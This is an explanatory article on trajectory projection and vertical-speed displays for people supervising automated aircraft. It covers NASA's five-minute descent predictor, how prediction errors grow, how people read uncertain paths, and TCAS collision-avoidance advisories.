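# Trajectory projection and vertical-speed displays for people supervising automated aircraft and vehicles

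## The displays and the supervisor's task

Trajectory projection displays draw the path that an automated aircraft or vehicle will follow if nobody intervenes. Vertical-speed displays show how fast an aircraft is climbing or descending, usually in feet per minute, and some color the scale to mark which rates are safe. Both are designed for supervisors, the people who monitor the automation and can change its instructions or take over. On an airliner the supervisors are the two pilots, who steer by hand for only a small part of most flights. A drone's supervisor is an operator at a screen, and a partly automated car's supervisor is the driver. Both displays are meant to show supervisors what the machine will do next while there is still time to step in.

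### A descent to 11,000 feet

An arrival into New York's Kennedy airport illustrates the difficulty. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues used it in a NASA simulator study, *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*. The aircraft had to cross a point named CAMRN at 11,000 feet and 250 knots. Before the descent, the flight management system (the computer that stores the route and calculates speeds and altitudes along it) had produced a planned path. A planned path is the route and altitudes programmed into the automation, whether or not the aircraft can still follow them. This one had the aircraft descend with the engines at idle at about 290 knots, then fly a shallower stretch just before CAMRN to slow down. At the top of the descent, an air traffic controller cleared the crew to descend but asked them to slow to 250 knots early because of other traffic.

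Jets have trouble slowing down while they descend. To lose speed, a jet flattens its descent, which puts it above the planned path. The supervisor then has to judge whether it will still reach 11,000 feet by the CAMRN waypoint.

The crew can read their altitude, airspeed and vertical speed, and a pointer shows how far they are above the planned path. They may also have a vertical situation display, a side view of the flight path that plots altitude against distance ahead. It shows the planned path in magenta and a white line extending from the aircraft symbol at the current angle of descent. The white line passes well above the crossing point, and the other indications also suggest that the crew will miss the restriction.

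The white line assumes that the present angle will continue, but the descent flattens only while the aircraft decelerates, and it steepens again once the speed settles at 250 knots. Etherington and colleagues explain that, in this simulated aircraft, the idle descent at 250 knots lost height faster than the one at 290, so the aircraft rejoined the plan at CAMRN without intervention. Pilots who see only the usual display almost always extend the speed brakes, panels that add drag, and waste fuel getting back to the magenta line.

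An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose an aircraft has 20 nautical miles to go and 6,500 feet to lose, with a ground speed of 300 knots and a vertical-speed reading of 800 feet per minute down. If both held, the aircraft would cover the 20 miles in four minutes, lose 3,200 feet and arrive 3,300 feet too high. But suppose it takes one minute to slow to 250 knots, covering about 4.6 miles and losing 800 feet. The remaining 15.4 miles then take 3.7 minutes, and the aircraft must descend at about 1,540 feet per minute to cross at the right altitude. Whether it can manage that rate at idle depends on its weight, its drag and the wind, which the vertical-speed scale doesn't show.

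Pilots use rules of thumb for this judgment. They allow three miles for every thousand feet, and they multiply ground speed by five to get the vertical speed for a three-degree descent (1,500 feet per minute at 300 knots). These rules work well in steady flight, as do the white line and the arc that many map displays draw where the aircraft should reach its selected altitude, but none of them allows for a change of speed that is still under way. Some newer equipment still uses the simple line. Garmin's *VSD Vertical Track Display* (2026) describes a line based on current ground speed and current vertical speed. The pilot can set it to reach anywhere from 30 seconds to five minutes ahead, and a longer line assumes that both speeds will stay constant for longer.

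A projected path is a calculation of where the vehicle will go if nobody intervenes, and its prediction horizon is how far ahead in time it reaches. The white line is a crude projected path. NASA's prototype drew a better one in green beside the magenta plan. It had a five-minute horizon and accounted for the deceleration and for upcoming changes in what the autopilot was doing.

According to Etherington and colleagues, Boeing airliners could fly a computed vertical plan from 1982, but a vertical situation display became an option on the 737 only in 2003. In between, pilots had the vertical plan mostly as text. In *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, a master's thesis at MIT, Vakil (1996) describes pilots flipping through pages of altitude and speed restrictions and building the profile in their heads, while the map showed the horizontal route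 as a magenta line. Yet the vertical path is harder to follow, because an autopilot turns the aircraft only by rolling it but controls height and speed with both pitch and thrust, and which of the two controls which can change during a single descent.

Pilots' own reports are consistent with this. Vakil's colleagues searched a US database where pilots can report their mistakes with some protection from penalties, and found 184 cases from 1990 to 1994 in which pilots were confused about what the automation was doing. Of these, 62.7% involved the vertical path or speed. Vakil warns that this figure may be too high, because controllers' radar detects altitude errors precisely, which gives pilots more reason to report them.

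### Supervising is a different job from steering

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the supervisor of a machine to the supervisor of a staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a person likewise sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information from a computer that does the moment-to-moment controlling. The person works in a cycle: they plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary and learn from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing is the important step in the New York descent, because the crew can see at once that they are above the plan but misjudge why and for how long.

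A pilot who steers by hand makes constant small corrections, and each one gives some feel for how the aircraft is responding. A supervisor acts rarely and relies more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. The supervisor has to detect a departure from what was intended, understand it, and act while the action can still help, so even a correct diagnosis is of little use if it comes one mile before CAMRN.

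People who only monitor a system tend to lose track of it, and inattention is only partly to blame. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a partly autonomous system with many parts produces more events than one person can follow. Its layers also hide detail from each other, which is efficient in normal operation but makes the machine's true state very hard to work out when something goes wrong. How closely people check a system also depends on how reliable they believe it is, and that belief may be wrong. Monitoring suffers, too, when people have other work to do. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

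The automation also changes modes during flight. A mode is the rule the automation is currently following, such as holding an altitude or a vertical speed. Vakil defines a mode by its targets, the controls it uses to reach them, and the conditions under which it switches to another mode. In a typical vertical-speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the chosen rate, while engine thrust maintains the airspeed. Near the selected altitude, a different mode levels the aircraft off and holds it there, which may happen minutes after the pilot last pressed a button. Some changes happen without any request from the pilot, as when the aircraft gets too fast and a protective mode engages.

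Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode confusion to misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how it behaves, and failing to predict what the next change will bring. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it will do and which mode comes next. The mode is usually shown in a strip of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display, which is easy to miss. On the early Airbus A320, pilots entered either a vertical speed or an angle of descent in the same window, depending on the mode. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute looked almost identical there to a much shallower one of 3.3 degrees, apart from a decimal point.

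Mode awareness is part of situation awareness, which consists of noticing what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. In the New York descent, the crew notice that they are high, understand that the deceleration is the cause, and anticipate that the aircraft will be back on the plan by CAMRN. The ordinary instruments help most with noticing. A projected path replaces the crew's own anticipation with a calculation, so its value depends on how good that calculation is and whether they know its assumptions.

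### Four kinds of information

A supervisor's screen can show where the vehicle is going, where its instructions would take it, what the supervisor is advised to do, and which limits the vehicle must not cross. These are easy to confuse because designers often put them on the same instrument in similar lines and colors.

The projected path shows where the vehicle is going, and the planned path shows where its instructions would take it. A crew that sees only the planned path, drawn as a magenta line, can mistake an hour-old plan for a forecast. A display can also give advice, such as a resolution advisory, which is an instruction from an onboard collision-avoidance system to fly or avoid certain vertical speeds. The pilot can follow it without knowing where the other aircraft is, which helps when there are only seconds to act but is a weakness if the advice is wrong. Limits include terrain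 and the safe flight envelope, the combinations of speed, climb or descent, and bank at which the aircraft stays controllable.

A colored vertical-speed scale can show either advice or limits. Red may mean that descending at this rate leads toward another aircraft, or that the aircraft could not hold this rate and stay under control. A supervisor who mistakes one meaning for the other may respond incorrectly. Similarly, a green line that passes through CAMRN at 11,000 feet is not evidence that the airspace along it is empty.

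Sheridan and Hennessy thought that a good system would give the supervisor all the information needed for a decision and no more, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions that need attention. It would also suggest actions, or at least show the likely results of the alternatives. A projected path that updates when the pilot adjusts the speed brakes comes close to showing those results. But each added line is one more thing to look at, and a display can fail because it shows too much.

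### What counts as an improvement

Researchers have judged these displays by very different standards. They form a ladder, from the easiest result to obtain to the one that matters most:

1. People like the display.
2. They feel better informed.
3. They answer questions about the situation correctly.
4. They detect a problem sooner.
5. They act better.
6. There are fewer accidents.

Two questionnaires recur in this research. One is the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements, alternately favorable and unfavorable, that people rate from 1 to 5. Each answer converts to 0 to 4 points, with more points for answers more favorable to the system. The sum times 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentile. Etherington and colleagues follow a common interpretation in which 63 to 80.3 is "good" and anything higher is "excellent".

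The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more workload. Workload has no rung of its own because it is a burden on the person. A low score is good if the job has become easier, but less so if it is low because the person has stopped watching.

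The fact that people like a display is weak evidence that they will use it. Pilots in the NASA study gave the green line average usability scores of 81.5 and 85 in the two crew roles, both "excellent", but many forgot about it and went back to the speed brakes when they got busy. Sheridan advised human-factors researchers to monitor what people do rather than what they say they do or say they like.

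A pilot who misses a mode change can't report it and may still feel well informed. Researchers therefore ask factual questions, such as which mode is active or what altitude the aircraft will reach next, rather than how informed pilots feel. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compares the two main techniques, SAGAT and SPAM. With SAGAT, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the questions. With SPAM, the experimenter asks them while the work continues and also measures how long the answers take.

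Correct answers are better evidence than confident ones, but awareness is only loosely related to performance. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers, using ten different measures of situation awareness, and found an average correlation with performance of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better-informed people may do slightly worse. A newer pooling of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), calls the association with task performance moderate, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Neither analysis measures what happens when a new display raises awareness, since a correlation only describes how two scores vary together. But both show that an improvement in performance can't be taken for granted.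 People can know exactly what is wrong and have no time to fix it, or do the right thing out of habit and be unable to explain it afterwards.

Detecting a problem sooner does not guarantee a better response either. The crew above the magenta line notice the deviation promptly, but if they misread it, they will only extend the speed brakes sooner.

The last inference, from better action in a simulator to fewer accidents, is the least certain. Participants in an experiment are rested, briefed and expecting something to happen. The NASA crews had watched a video of the same arrival, with the same early slowdown, before they flew it. In airline service, a pilot may go years without meeting the situation a display was designed for, and may start to rely on the display and accept tighter clearances. Airline accidents are so rare that even a very useful display could take many years to have a detectable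 effect on accident rates, and training, traffic and aircraft would change meanwhile.

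## How a future path is calculated, and where it goes wrong

The idea of showing people a vehicle's future path goes back to the 1950s, when engineers were trying to help people steer vehicles that respond slowly, such as submarines. A submarine that is still sinking when it reaches the right depth will go past it, so the person steering has to act on a depth the submarine hasn't reached yet.

Engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed quickening, which changes what the needle shows. An ordinary needle shows the error, meaning the distance between the vehicle and its target. A quickened one adds a multiple of the rate at which the error is changing, and sometimes a multiple of its acceleration:

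displayed error = error + k₁ × (rate of change of error) + k₂ × (acceleration of error)

Suppose an aircraft is 500 feet below its target altitude and climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, with k₁ set to half a minute and k₂ to zero. The error is 500 feet and shrinks by 1,000 feet per minute, so the needle shows 500 − (0.5 × 1,000), or zero. To keep it at zero, the pilot has to ease off the climb as the gap closes, and the aircraft settles at the target without overshooting. This makes steering much easier, but a pilot with no other instrument couldn't tell from the zero reading that the aircraft is still 500 feet low.

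Predictor instruments, which the engineering psychologist Charles Kelley developed for submarines around 1960, show the vehicle's future path separately from its present position. A fast computer model repeatedly simulated the submarine's motion ahead of real time, and the instrument drew the depths the submarine would pass through next. The algebra overlaps with that of quickening. In the example above, zero is also the error that a straight-line forecast gives for 30 seconds ahead. But quickening combines the present and the future into one number, and engineers choose the multipliers to make steering smooth, whether or not they give a good forecast. A predictor shows where the vehicle is, where it is going and when it will get there. A supervisor needs that path to decide whether to step in, though someone who steers continuously may need only the single number.

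### From a straight line to a model of the aircraft

The simplest projected path assumes a constant rate. If x is the present position, v is the rate at which it is changing and T is the time ahead, the future position is

x + vT

*Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997) describes a simulator study of traffic avoidance in which pilots saw a line extending from the nose of the aircraft symbol to the point the aircraft would reach in 45 seconds at its current heading and airspeed. At the study's prescribed 325 knots, the line covered about four nautical miles. Not much usually changes in 45 seconds, so assuming a constant heading and airspeed is fairly safe. The assumption is less safe for a descent, which takes many minutes.

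In a hypothetical descent, an aircraft has four minutes to lose 7,000 feet. It descends at 1,000 feet per minute for the first minute while it slows down, then at 2,000 feet per minute for the remaining three minutes once its speed has settled. It loses 1,000 + 6,000 = 7,000 feet and arrives on target. However, a straight-line projection made at the start extends the initial rate over all four minutes. This gives a loss of only 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 feet, so the line ends 3,000 feet too high.

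Waiting doesn't help the crew during the first minute. After 30 seconds, the aircraft has lost 500 feet and has three and a half minutes left, but the line still ends 3,000 feet too high, as it does after 59 seconds. Then the descent steepens and the error disappears. A crew that believed the line would want to descend at 1,750 feet per minute from the beginning. If they used the speed brakes to do so for the first minute and then retracted them, the aircraft would lose 7,750 feet in all and end up 750 feet too low, unless someone added thrust.

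The slowed descent into New York has the same shape. Etherington and colleagues compare the planned path to a hockey stick, with a long steep shaft followed by a short shallow blade. The early slowdown puts the shallow part first, and a straight line drawn during that part continues its slope all the way to the crossing point.

An obvious refinement is to assume constant acceleration, where a is the rate at which v is changing:

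x + vT + aT²/2

The extra term allows for a rate that is already changing, and it works well over short periods. In the invented descent, it makes the prediction worse. During the first minute the vertical speed is a steady 1,000 feet per minute, so a is zero and the prediction is unchanged. Suppose the change to 2,000 feet per minute then takes ten seconds. During those seconds the descent rate is increasing by 6,000 feet per minute every minute, and with three minutes to go, the formula predicts that the aircraft will lose another 3,000 + 27,000 = 30,000 feet. The same problem occurs with airspeed. If a jet takes one minute to slow from 300 to 250 knots, the formula predicts that it will be down to 50 knots after five minutes, which is far too slow to fly.

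Both formulas fail because they continue a trend without knowing what causes it or when it will end. The cause here is an exchange between speed and height. Torres-Pomales (2019), in *CASPEr*, a NASA report on testing predictors, combines the two in a single measure called energy height:

energy height = h + v²/2g

Here h is altitude, v is true airspeed (speed relative to the surrounding air) and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If drag removes energy equivalent to 2,000 feet of altitude every minute with the engines at idle, an aircraft holding a steady speed descends at 2,000 feet per minute. Slowing from 290 to 250 knots, if these are true airspeeds, supplies energy worth about 950 feet. An aircraft that slows this much in one minute therefore descends only about 1,050 feet, which roughly matches the shallow first minute of the invented descent.

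A simulation can project the aircraft's path by starting from its present position and speed, calculating the forces on it, moving it forward by a small time step, and repeating. Drag changes with speed, weight and flap setting, so the program needs a model of the particular aircraft. It also needs the autopilot's instruction to stop slowing at 250 knots, because that can't be calculated from aerodynamics.

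### Adding the automation's own rules

Vakil built a predictor at MIT in 1996 that took the autopilot's rules into account but used very simple mathematics for the flight itself. It worked in stretches:

1. Extend the aircraft's present direction of flight in a straight line until it meets a target, such as the altitude the pilots have selected or the programmed path.
2. Check whether the airspeed, if it goes on changing at its present rate, will reach a limit first. If so, end the stretch there.
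3. Find out which mode the autopilot will switch to at that point.
4. Draw the next stretch as the new mode would fly it, and carry on to the next change.

One of Vakil's illustrations shows an aircraft in vertical-speed mode, climbing too steeply for its altitude and losing airspeed. A green line shows the projected path, which continues upward for about five nautical miles and then bends. At the bend, a protective mode will take over, set the engines to maximum climb thrust and adjust pitch to hold a minimum speed, making the climb shallower. About 40 miles ahead, the line levels off at the selected 39,000 feet. A yellow circle marks the uncommanded change, and a green circle marks the programmed one. A projection that assumed a constant climb rate would have continued straight past the bend, showing a climb the aircraft couldn't sustain.

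As Vakil describes it, though, this method would probably still get the invented descent wrong. The aircraft settles at its new speed without changing mode, so nothing would end the first straight stretch, and the line would show the aircraft 3,000 feet too high. Prediction was also easier in the MIT simulator than it would be in a real airliner, because the simulated autopilot was simplified and the predictor's designer knew all its rules. Vakil couldn't find satisfactory published answers to some questions about how real autopilots behave, and wrote a small set of rules for the simulator instead. One rule was that the selected altitude overrides the programmed path.

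NASA's five-minute predictor simulates the flight, taking the active modes into account. *Trajectory Prediction and Alerting for Aircraft Mode and Energy State Awareness* (Shish, Kaneshige and colleagues, 2015) presents it along with alerts to warn pilots about the effects of problematic autopilot inputs. *Emerging Technologies for Airplane State Awareness and Prediction*, a set of NASA slides by Schuet, outlines how it works. The program takes in the aircraft's state, the flight plan, and the active modes and their targets. It uses models of the flight management system, the autopilot and the autothrottle to predict their commands, and a simplified model of the aircraft to predict its response.

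The aircraft model treats bank, flight path angle and thrust as first-order systems with rate limits. Each moves toward its commanded value quickly at first and more slowly as the gap closes, but never faster than a set limit. If the autopilot commands a change from a two-degree descent to a four-degree one and the time constant is five seconds, the aircraft will have made 63% of the change after five seconds and 95% after fifteen. The model is much cruder than a training simulator, but it needs to be quick to compute because the program has to produce a new five-minute forecast every second.

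Such a program can therefore predict the steeper descent that follows the slowdown into New York and mark where the autopilot will capture the selected altitude. According to Etherington and colleagues, it calculates the path as if the flaps and landing gear will stay as they are and nobody will give the automation new instructions. It doesn't account in advance for the crew extending the flaps at the usual points on the approach, but it redraws the path as soon as they do.

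### How errors grow

Even a good model starts from slightly wrong measurements and assumptions, and the resulting error grows the further ahead it predicts. If the vertical speed is wrong by 100 feet per minute, the predicted altitude is wrong by 100 feet after one minute and 500 feet after five. If the acceleration is wrong by a constant amount a, the predicted position is wrong by aT²/2 after time T, so the error grows with the square of time.

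| Time ahead | Vertical speed wrong by 100 ft/min | Vertical acceleration wrong by 100 ft/min per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 ft | 50 ft |
| 2 minutes | 200 ft | 200 ft |
| 5 minutes | 500 ft | 1,250 ft |

Mistakes about the automation follow a different pattern, which depends on whether a predicted change happens late or never happens. If the steeper part of the invented descent begins 20 seconds later than predicted, the aircraft ends up about 330 feet above the forecast and stays that far above it for the rest of the descent. If the steeper part never begins, perhaps because the program has the wrong target speed, the error grows by 1,000 feet every minute.

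Wind carries the aircraft over the ground but has little effect on how fast it descends. An unexpected 20-knot tailwind carries it an extra 1.7 nautical miles in five minutes, which would leave it about 550 feet too high on a path that loses 1,000 feet every three miles. NASA's predictor allows for the wind the aircraft is in now, but wind usually changes with altitude. Torres-Pomales planned tests in which the wind changed by up to five knots per thousand feet, or up to 35 knots over a 7,000-foot descent. Etherington and colleagues say the prediction stops at five minutes because the forecast is uncertain.

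People also change the outcome, which makes it less clear what should count as an error. If a projected path shows the aircraft missing a restriction and the crew extend the speed brakes to meet it, the forecast was wrong only because the crew acted on it. A controller's new instruction can also make a good forecast obsolete. Anyone testing a predictor therefore has to control what the pilots do.

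Torres-Pomales replaced the pilot with software and flew a detailed simulation of an airliner into Memphis. Once a second, the program recorded the predicted position, altitude and airspeed for every second from the present to 299 seconds ahead, and later compared each prediction with what the aircraft did:

error = value predicted at time t for τ seconds ahead − value observed at time t + τ

A 15-minute flight gives 270,000 such errors for each quantity. The first tests combined seven arrival routes with four runways, for 28 flights. Conditions were very favorable because there was no wind, nobody intervened, and the predictor received the aircraft's true state instead of sensor readings. The full plan had 195 flights, including some with wind, different weights and pilot interventions, but the 2019 report covers only these 28.

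On the baseline flight, the altitude forecasts were mostly within 200 feet, and the worst was off by about 600 feet. Over all 28 flights, the average error was close to zero. The typical altitude error (the root mean square) stayed below about 250 feet and grew with the forecast horizon, as expected. The worst errors were six to ten times larger than the typical ones. The worst altitude errors came at horizons of roughly 25 to 125 seconds rather than at five minutes, which Torres-Pomales calls completely unexpected.

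Many of the large errors came from the predictor's model of the route. Airliners normally begin a turn before a waypoint and cut the corner, but the predictor modeled them as flying over the waypoint before turning. Its errors were largest where the arrival route had few waypoints and met the final approach at about a right angle. On one approach that needed a 180-degree turn, the simulated aircraft turned left, but every forecast showed it turning right. On another, the five-minute forecast showed the aircraft still flying at about 190 knots near the runway, when it would slow to 130. The assumption that the flap setting stays constant might explain this, though Torres-Pomales suspects faulty predictions of mode changes in some such cases. The software also produced hundreds of invalid values on most flights.

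These are faults of one prototype, and most look fixable. But the predictor failed this badly in still air with perfect information, and it was least accurate on the approach, close to the ground, where a crew has the least time to notice. In a brief safety analysis, Torres-Pomales rates losing the green line as a minor failure, because pilots have other instruments, but rates a misleading line without any warning as potentially major or worse. Designers therefore need to know more than that the median error is near zero. They need to know how bad the worst forecasts are and whether the crew could recognize them.

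### How people read an uncertain path

A single green line doesn't show how wrong it might be, so supervisors have to estimate the error themselves. Laboratory studies suggest that they will tend to underestimate it. In *Overconfidence in Projecting Uncertain Spatial Trajectories*, Herdener, Wickens and colleagues (2016) had people predict the movements of an object whose speed and heading varied at random from one trial to the next. In the first experiment, 83 students saw where the object started and one place it might be a little later, then clicked where they expected it to be after three times as long. After 20 rounds with feedback, they saw circles on the map and estimated the chance that the object would end up inside each one.

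The students learned the typical path fairly well, and judged its direction much better than its distance, but they overestimated how tightly the endpoints clustered. For circles near the center, they put the chance that a path would end inside at 40% when it was 32%. Students who predicted the typical path well were no better than others at judging the spread, so experience at guessing where an aircraft will go may not teach pilots how far off they could be. However, the students also gave chances that were too high for circles far from the center, where a belief in tight clustering should have led them to give low ones. Some of the bias may be a habit of overstating small probabilities, although it also appeared when the researchers asked for counts instead of percentages.

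In another experiment by Herdener and colleagues, the paths were nonlinear, and people predicted even the typical path poorly. *Is Acceleration Used for Ocular Pursuit and Spatial Estimation during Prediction Motion?* found errors in a consistent direction when people watched an object disappear and judged where it should reappear. They tended not to place it far enough along if it had been speeding up, and placed it too far along if it had been slowing down, much as if they had assumed its speed was constant. Those were simple objects on a screen, but the straight line is wrong in the same way. A pilot who extrapolates by eye during the slowdown into New York will probably expect to be too high, whether or not the display draws a white line.

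Overconfidence about spread is common but not universal. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2019), in *Model of variability estimation*, reviewed the research and reported that participants in their own laboratory's experiments underestimated the variability of paths by as much as 30%. Some of the laboratory's later experiments found accurate estimates or even overestimates. When people judged how much the angles of nine lines shown in quick succession varied, they overestimated the variation by 50%. Wickens and colleagues think memory accounts for much of the difference, since people forget some of the paths they see one at a time over half a minute. They also point out that many of the studies test only one level of true variability, which is a weakness because someone who always gives a middling answer will seem overconfident when the true spread is large and underconfident when it is small.

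A display that shows the spread of possible paths spares people from having to remember it, but they can still misread the display. The best-known example is the cone that the US National Weather Service draws around a hurricane's forecast track. In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg (2021) explain that forecasters size the cone to contain about two thirds of recent forecast errors, so roughly one storm in three should leave it. Many people assume that places outside the cone are safe, and some think that a widening cone means a growing storm. In *Effect of Visualization Training on Uncertain Spatial Trajectory Predictions*, Pugh, Wickens and colleagues (2018) tested a visualization as a training aid for predicting uncertain paths, but Witt and Clegg report that the cones did little to improve people's understanding of the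 variability.

Witt and Clegg tested an alternative that shows many possible paths at once, with small symbols moving along them. People who saw the moving symbols marked larger evacuation zones than people who saw a cone, and their decisions changed more gradually from the center of the forecast to its edge. Static lines produced similar evacuation rates, so the number of paths seems to matter more than the movement. The gradual change is good evidence of better understanding, because the real risk has no sharp boundary. The larger zones are weaker evidence, since a display could produce them by alarming people.

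People shown many paths can give too much weight to any path that passes through the place of interest. In one experiment described by Witt and Clegg, people chose which of two oil rigs a hurricane was more likely to damage. The rig nearer the center of the forecast was always the right answer, but when only the farther rig lay on one of the drawn paths, people chose it 40% of the time. *Recording and communicating uncertainty in science*, a paper on how geologists handle variable data, notes that the effect is stronger when there are fewer paths, for instance when one of nine crosses the place rather than one of 33. But a vertical situation display is a small strip below the map, and 33 descent paths would cover most of what the crew need to see on it.

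These studies used storms and moving dots, and most participants were not experts, so it is uncertain how much carries over to pilots. Some of the uncertainty in an aircraft's path is also of a different kind. Wind and small errors in vertical speed produce a smooth spread of possible paths, which a shaded band could represent. But an autopilot either captures an altitude or flies through it, and the aircraft at Memphis was going to turn either left or right. Witt and Clegg mention a similar case from 2017, when many forecasts had Hurricane Irma going up one coast of Florida or the other, and the cone did not show this. For a supervisor who wants to know whether the aircraft will level off, two separate lines with the mode change marked on each would be more useful than a band centered on a path the aircraft is very unlikely to take.

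## How colors on a vertical-speed scale are set

A vertical-speed scale is simpler than a projected path because it shows one number, on a dial or a narrow tape. Coloring the scale adds a forecast, because each segment's color depends on a calculation of what would happen at that rate. Designers have used three such calculations: whether the aircraft would collide with another, whether it would come too close to another, and whether it could hold that rate at all.

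### Measuring vertical speed

The traditional instrument responds to changes in air pressure, which falls as an aircraft climbs. It has a flexible capsule inside a case that is airtight except for a narrow leak. Outside air enters the capsule through an open tube but enters the case only through the leak. In a climb, the pressure therefore drops at once in the capsule but more slowly in the case, and the difference squeezes the capsule and moves the needle. Once the climb is steady, the difference is proportional to the rate of climb.

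The leak makes the measurement possible, but it also delays it. If the case pressure follows the outside pressure with a time constant of τ seconds, then t seconds after a level aircraft begins a steady climb at rate R, the needle shows

reading = R × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

If the time constant is three seconds and the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, the needle shows about 950 after three seconds and 1,300 after six. A pilot who keeps pulling until the needle reaches the intended rate will therefore climb too fast. A narrower leak would produce a larger pressure difference, which is easier to measure, but would lengthen the delay. Instantaneous vertical-speed indicators shorten the delay with small pumps that respond to vertical acceleration, and modern airliners combine pressure measurements with data from inertial sensors. Pilots using the colored scales need a fast reading because they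 may have only seconds to bring the needle into an arc.

Vertical speed also follows from how fast the aircraft is moving and how steeply:

vertical speed = V sin γ

V is the true airspeed and γ is the flight path angle relative to the air. One knot is about 101 feet per minute. For a three-degree path over the ground, the vertical speed in feet per minute is 5.3 times the ground speed in knots, so the pilots' rule of multiplying by five gives a slightly low figure. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft approaching a runway needs about 740 feet per minute, and the rule gives 700. If a headwind cuts its ground speed to 120 knots, the rule gives 600. The right vertical speed for the same path depends on the wind, so a fixed mark on the scale couldn't show it.

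### Red and green for avoiding a collision

The most widespread colored scale belongs to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. The European Union (2025) requires either its version 7.1 logic or a newer system, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered airplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or carry more than 19 passengers. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the version 7.1 logic in a booklet. In an invented encounter that illustrates the steps, an airliner is flying level at about 15,000 feet toward another that is also level and 200 feet higher. They are closing at 600 knots.

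1. TCAS queries the other aircraft's transponder about once a second. From the replies it works out the distance, the difference in altitude and how fast both are changing.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the approximate time to closest approach. At this altitude, a resolution advisory needs a time below 30 seconds, or about five nautical miles at 600 knots. The aircraft must also be within 600 feet vertically or on course to reach the same altitude within 30 seconds. A milder traffic advisory comes earlier, at 45 seconds, and only prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready.
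3. It projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach and simulates its own aircraft climbing and descending. The simulation assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. In 30 seconds that changes the altitude by about 590 feet. A climb would end 390 feet above the other aircraft and a descent 790 feet below it, so TCAS chooses the descent.
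4. It picks the mildest instruction that gives the required separation, which is 400 feet at this altitude. Merely forbidding a climb would leave the aircraft 200 feet apart, so the instruction has to be to descend.
5. A voice calls "Descend, descend". The scale turns green between 1,500 and 2,000 feet per minute down, and red over every shallower descent and every climb.
6. TCAS repeats the assessment every second. About 15 seconds into this encounter, the aircraft are 400 feet apart and the instruction weakens to "Level off", which keeps the crew from straying further from their altitude than necessary. Once the aircraft have passed each other, the voice calls "Clear of conflict".

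If both aircraft have TCAS, the first system to select a direction transmits a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If the other aircraft then maneuvers so that the first instruction won't work, TCAS can call for a climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. TCAS is designed for a response to these later instructions within two and a half seconds.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organization, sets nearly the same figures as a standard for pilots: a delay of five seconds and an acceleration of a quarter of g at first, then two and a half seconds and a third of g. At 1,500 feet per minute, each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet. The guide also includes a rule for how many degrees to change the aircraft's nose angle: 1,000 divided by the true airspeed in knots, or four degrees at 250 knots. The formula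 for vertical speed gives 3.4 degrees, so the rule gives a slightly stronger response.

Some advisories require no change in vertical speed. If the aircraft is level and the danger is below, the scale may show red over all descents and no green, with the call "Monitor vertical speed". The pilot only has to keep the needle out of the red. Instead of a colored scale, other aircraft show these advisories as a red or orange shape on the artificial horizon, marking the nose angles to avoid. EUROCONTROL notes that this display has no green area to fly toward.

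The spoken instructions matter as much as the colored arcs. Earlier versions of TCAS said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a pilot had to climb or descend more slowly, and some pilots did the opposite. According to the FAA, version 7.1 therefore replaced this call with "Level off, level off", even where a slower climb or descent would have been enough. The instruction "Maintain vertical speed" can still cause trouble. TCAS may give it when a pilot has been slow to obey a climb instruction and the aircraft is still descending fast. If the pilot has just begun to pull up, the needle may already be in the newly drawn red area when the pilot looks at it.

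TCAS also shares the main weakness of the straight-line projected path. It doesn't take into account the altitude the crew has selected, so it projects that a climbing aircraft will keep climbing. EUROCONTROL reports that most resolution advisories occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. Many of these aircraft would have leveled off safely. International guidance recommends reducing vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute or less for the last 1,000 feet when the crew knows of traffic at the next level, which lengthens the calculated time to a collision. But a crew can't tell during the event whether an advisory is unnecessary, and the rules require them to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

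### Bands for remote pilots

The European requirement to carry TCAS or ACAS Xa exempts unmanned aircraft, and their pilots can't look out of a window. Detect-and-avoid displays are meant to help these pilots act earlier than TCAS would prompt them to, while they still have a choice of maneuvers. The pilots try to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, meaning they keep a minimum separation much larger than the one needed to avoid a collision.

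NASA publishes software called DAIDALUS that calculates which maneuvers would do this. It tests ranges of heading, ground speed, vertical speed and altitude, and assumes the other aircraft will keep flying as it is. A designer can set the software to treat the remote pilot's maneuver as instantaneous or to allow for the time it takes.

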